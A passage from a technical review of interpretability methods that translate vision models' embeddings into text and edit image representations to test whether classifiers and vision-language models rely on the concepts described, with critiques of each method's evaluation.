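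The same equation also implies a weakness, since a phrase can score well just because it is related to the name of a high-scoring class. In one example, a classifier mistook a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and the explanation mentioned lava and a bright red glow. Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that changes in colour easily mislead the classifier. That may be right, but the explanation could have mentioned lava whatever caused the mistake, because lava is related to the word "volcano".

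The network is also unreliable for unfamiliar phrases. Sammani and Deligiannis trained it on 900 class names and had it predict the weights for the other 100. With these weights, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 33.3% of images from the 100 new classes when all 1,000 classes were options, compared with 13.0% for an earlier method. For one large vision transformer, accuracy with the predicted weights was only 2.2%.

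To write full sentences, they use a search like ZeroCap's, which produces 20 candidates per image, and keep the one that CLIP rates as the best match for the photograph. They measure faithfulness in three ways and compare the results with systems trained on ImageNet-X, a dataset of explanations for ImageNet categories:

- CLIP's similarity between the explanation and the photograph. With ResNet-50 this was 30.6, compared with about 28.5 for the trained systems. But CLIP had also selected the sentence, which gives the method an advantage.
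- The visual similarity between the photograph and a picture that Stable Diffusion generates from the explanation. The method did slightly better here.
- The cosine similarity between the classifier's own vectors for those two pictures. With ResNet-50 this was 0.708, within the trained systems' range of 0.703 to 0.710. With DINOv2 it was 0.314, below their range of 0.354 to 0.362.

Only the third measure involves the classifier, and it shows no clear advantage. Sammani and Deligiannis consider cosine similarity a poor measure of shared meaning, but the other two measures mostly test whether the text fits the photograph.

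### Making any classifier searchable by text

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models*, reverse the direction and map image vectors into the text encoder's space. Write $\tilde f$ for the mapped image vector, $u_i$ for the text vector of class name $i$, and $o_i$ for the probability that the original classifier gives that class. Training minimizes

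$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i o_i \log \frac{\exp(\tilde f \cdot u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde f \cdot u_j)},$$

so the new scores should reproduce the original probabilities, including the mistakes. This needs no labels. Across the classifiers tested, accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points on average. Anyone can then compare an image with any phrase. Sammani and colleagues prefer this to the map into CLIP's space that Moayeri and colleagues use, which they argue mostly interprets CLIP.

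For a picture of a dumbbell, the best-matching phrase was about an arm lifting at the side. This fits a known bias, since most training photographs of dumbbells include an arm. But two photographs with the same class probabilities have the same training target, even if only one shows an arm. The phrase could therefore have come from the classifier's reliance on arms or from the text encoder's association between dumbbells and lifting. Comparing photographs of dumbbells with and without arms would help distinguish these explanations.

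Sammani and colleagues also build a classifier that works through words. It scores the image against 20,000 common English words, then combines those scores into class scores:

$$S = \tilde f\, C^\top C\, U^\top,$$

where the rows of $C$ are word vectors and the rows of $U$ are class-name vectors. With a ResNet-50, this classifier was 73.9% accurate, compared with the original's 76.1%. The high accuracy doesn't prove that the words explain the decisions. If $C$ held 20,000 random vectors instead, $C^\top C$ would be close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the formula would give nearly the same classifications as $\tilde f\,U^\top$, with no meaningful words involved. People can change a word's score and check how the prediction responds, but this tests the new classifier. The original has no such step.

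### Translating only what contributes to the decision

*Text-To-Concept* and similar methods translate the whole image vector, which is how a cat prediction ended up with the explanation "cushions". TEXTER, the method in *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features*, first selects the features that contributed most to the predicted class, in five steps:

1. Integrated gradients, an established method for dividing a score among its inputs, gives each feature a contribution. When the last layer is linear and the baseline is zero, feature $j$ contributes $f_j w_{cj}$ to the score of class $c$.
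2. TEXTER keeps the six features with the largest contributions.
3. It adjusts an artificial image until those features respond strongly. The result is called a concept image.
4. A linear map turns the classifier's vector for the concept image into a CLIP vector.
5. TEXTER returns the three closest descriptions from a list of 130. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of these from the class name alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class name.

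For the cat, this produced "whisker spots". The method can also explain a class the classifier didn't predict. When a classifier misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, the explanation for "stick insect" included slender antennae, probably because of twigs in the background.

However, a large contribution doesn't always affect the decision. In the example at the start of this section, grass contributes $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ to the score for "cow", more than the mane does, but it contributes just as much to "horse", so it has no effect on which class wins.

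The researchers first checked whether the classifier gives a concept image the same label as the original photograph. It did for 83% of images with ResNet-50 and 99% with a vision transformer, though the transformer's figure was only 11% without a sparse autoencoder to separate its features. So the selected features are usually enough to produce the label. This is expected because TEXTER chose them for raising that label's score. The test doesn't show that the label would change without them.

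A test of the descriptions compared the classifier's vectors for pictures generated from them with its vectors for the concept images. With ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.638 for TEXTER, 0.603 for *Text-To-Concept* and 0.587 for random descriptions from the same list. But TEXTER chooses its descriptions to match these concept images, so the comparison favours it.

### Removing what the classifier ignores

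Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, divide the vector by what the last layer can and can't respond to. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the class weights, the class scores are $Wf$. A direction $\nu$ belongs to the null space of $W$ if $W\nu = 0$, and then

$$W(f+\nu) = Wf.$$

Moving the vector $f$ in a direction that lies in the null space leaves every class score unchanged. Yadid and colleagues find the null space with singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into separate directions. They subtract the part of $f$ that lies in it, which gives a second vector $\tilde f$ with the same class scores. They then map both vectors into CLIP's space with a linear map and compute two scores. The image score is the angle between the mapped vectors. The attribute score is how much the angle to a text such as "an image of a jellyfish" changes from the first mapped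 vector to the second.

An ideal classifier would have a large image score, because it ignores things like colour and background, and an attribute score near zero for the correct class. On the rough scale in the *Make it SING* supplement, image scores below 10° and attribute scores below 3° correspond to barely perceptible changes. Of the five classifiers in the main comparison, a vision transformer pretrained with DINO had the best ratio of image score to attribute score. Its attribute scores were typically below 1°, while ResNet-50's were larger and more variable. Yadid and colleagues conclude that ResNet-50 leaves some class-relevant information in the part it ignores.

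Changes in the null space left the class scores almost unchanged, while changes of the same size in random directions had a noticeable effect. Changes in the null space can also move a vector towards a phrase such as "an image of a jellyfish". A decoder for CLIP vectors might then report a jellyfish that has no influence on the classifier's output.

The comparison between models is less certain. ResNet-50's vectors have 2,048 numbers, so with 1,000 classes its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. In the supplement's code, the DINO model's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so its null space is guaranteed to have only 24. The DINO model may therefore change less partly because there is less to remove.

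The map into CLIP can also exaggerate how much information is lost when part of the vector is removed. Suppose two numbers in the vector both equal 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise, but the classifier uses only the first. A typical linear fit gives each a weight of 0.5 when predicting CLIP's "dog" coordinate. Removing the second number halves that coordinate, even though the classifier can still recognize dogs from the first. A large attribute score therefore doesn't prove that the classifier has lost anything useful.

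### Editing the part that was read

Two experiments from late 2026 change a vision-language model's internal representation of an image to see whether its answers change too. Both work on patch tokens, not pooled embeddings.

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) first studied how models read printed words. They placed random words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and identified the attention heads (units that move information between positions) whose output pointed to the right word. When they replaced the output of the top 10% of these heads with its average, the model could no longer transcribe the words. The same heads also produced words for ordinary objects. For example, when the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B output "feathers".

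Adding up the weights of these heads gives a matrix that turns any image token into a word prediction. An approximate inverse of the matrix gives a direction $v_c$ for each word $c$. To replace an ant with an iPod, Feucht and colleagues edit every image token $a$ at every layer:

$$a^* = a - \lambda v_{\text{ant}} + \alpha\lambda v_{\text{iPod}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{a \cdot v_{\text{ant}}}{\|v_{\text{ant}}\|^2}.$$

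Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the token already points towards "ant", so tokens unrelated to the ant hardly change. Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod on a plant stem, with a glossy reddish-brown finish that presumably came from the ant. In another picture, Qwen3-VL-8B described a tractor as a revolver modified to resemble a classic car. The edit had left the wheels and licence plate in place, and the model worked them into its description.

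For 256 random images, a language model rated how prominent the old and new objects were in the description, how much else had changed, and how well the text was written. The edits worked better than similar edits using the model's ordinary output vectors for the same words. They worked best with $\alpha$ above 1, and the examples use 4 or 5, so the edit adds the new object several times more strongly than it removes the old one. These results show that the model responds to these directions, but not necessarily that it relies on them at their natural strength. Removing "ant" without adding anything would be a more direct test.

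de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, get their directions from the model's own response to a question. They fix a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and compute how small changes in the image tokens would change the output. Averaging this over a few images gives a matrix $J$. The approximate score of an answer $t$ is then

$$z_t = w_t^\top J(\hat v - \hat v_0),$$

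where $w_t$ is the model's output vector for the word $t$, $\hat v$ is the average of the tokens covering the object, and $\hat v_0$ is the mean of such averages over the sample images. To turn a yellow object pink, they add a multiple of $J^\top(w_{\text{pink}} - w_{\text{yellow}})$ to each of the object's tokens. They then ask a different question from the one used to compute $J$.

For each of several methods, the table shows how well it read the tokens and how often an edit along its directions produced the intended answer. The model is Qwen3-VL-4B. The trained probe and *Decoder-as-a-Probe* used 16 images per concept, and the reading tests had four possible answers.

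| Method | Reads object name | Edit changes name | Reads colour | Edit changes colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 86.8% | 9.7% | 55.0% | 26.0% |
| Nearest input word vector | 61.4% | 4.7% | 51.7% | 6.8% |
| *Decoder-as-a-Probe* | 78.7% | 43.8% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| The model's own answers | 82.3% | – | 90.0% | – |

The trained probe named objects more accurately than the model itself, but edits along the probe's directions rarely produced the intended name. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which directions affect the model's answers. The model may still use the information the probe reads. A probe's weights also cancel out irrelevant variation, so moving along them isn't the same as adding that information.

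*Decoder-as-a-Probe* has an advantage in this test because it uses the directions that should change the answer most. The edits are also large. At this strength, each edit is as long as the object's average token vector. A direction could push the model towards the word "pink" without representing a pink object. De Senneville and colleagues found that their directions make it surprisingly easy to attack the model by altering an image's pixels.

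Indirect questions help to rule this out. After an edit turned a yellow taxi pink, the researchers asked what was unusual about the picture, and the model's answer reflected the new colour. When they removed "blurry" from another taxi, the model's description of it changed from moving to stopped. Side effects were also fairly small. When the researchers set each method's strength so that 40% of edits to yes-or-no attributes succeeded, the object's name changed in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the trained probe.

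### What a pooled embedding would require

A similar test on a pooled embedding first needs an output that depends on the embedding, such as a classifier trained on DINOv2 vectors. Suppose the decoder writes "a husky in the snow" and the classifier predicts "husky". To find out whether the snow matters, one could:

1. Find a change $d$ that removes snow, for example from matched photographs of dogs with and without snow.
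2. Decode $f + d$ and check that the text loses the snow but keeps the dog.
3. Write down in advance what the new text predicts. If the classifier relies on snow, the probability of "husky" should fall.
4. Run the classifier on $f + d$ and compare the result with changes of the same length in unrelated directions.

With a linear classifier, the score for "husky" relative to "wolf" changes by exactly $(w_{\text{husky}} - w_{\text{wolf}}) \cdot d$ when the embedding changes by $d$. If the text changes but the differences between class scores stay the same, the decoder can recover the snow from the embedding, but this classifier doesn't use it for this photograph. If the scores shift but the text stays the same, the text omits something the classifier uses. If both change as predicted, real photographs of huskies without snow should produce similar changes, which would help rule out the possibility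 that the result is an artifact of an unnatural vector.

Lancaster decodes averages of hidden states that it computes outside the model, so editing an average changes only the decoder's text. To affect the model, one could instead add $d$ to the hidden state at every image position in layer 52, which moves the average by exactly $d$, and let the model continue to its answer. If this removes the snow from the decoded text, the model should also stop mentioning snow when someone asks about the weather. If it still mentions snow, the result would be hard to interpret, because many different edits to the separate positions produce the same change in the average, and the model may respond to only some of them.
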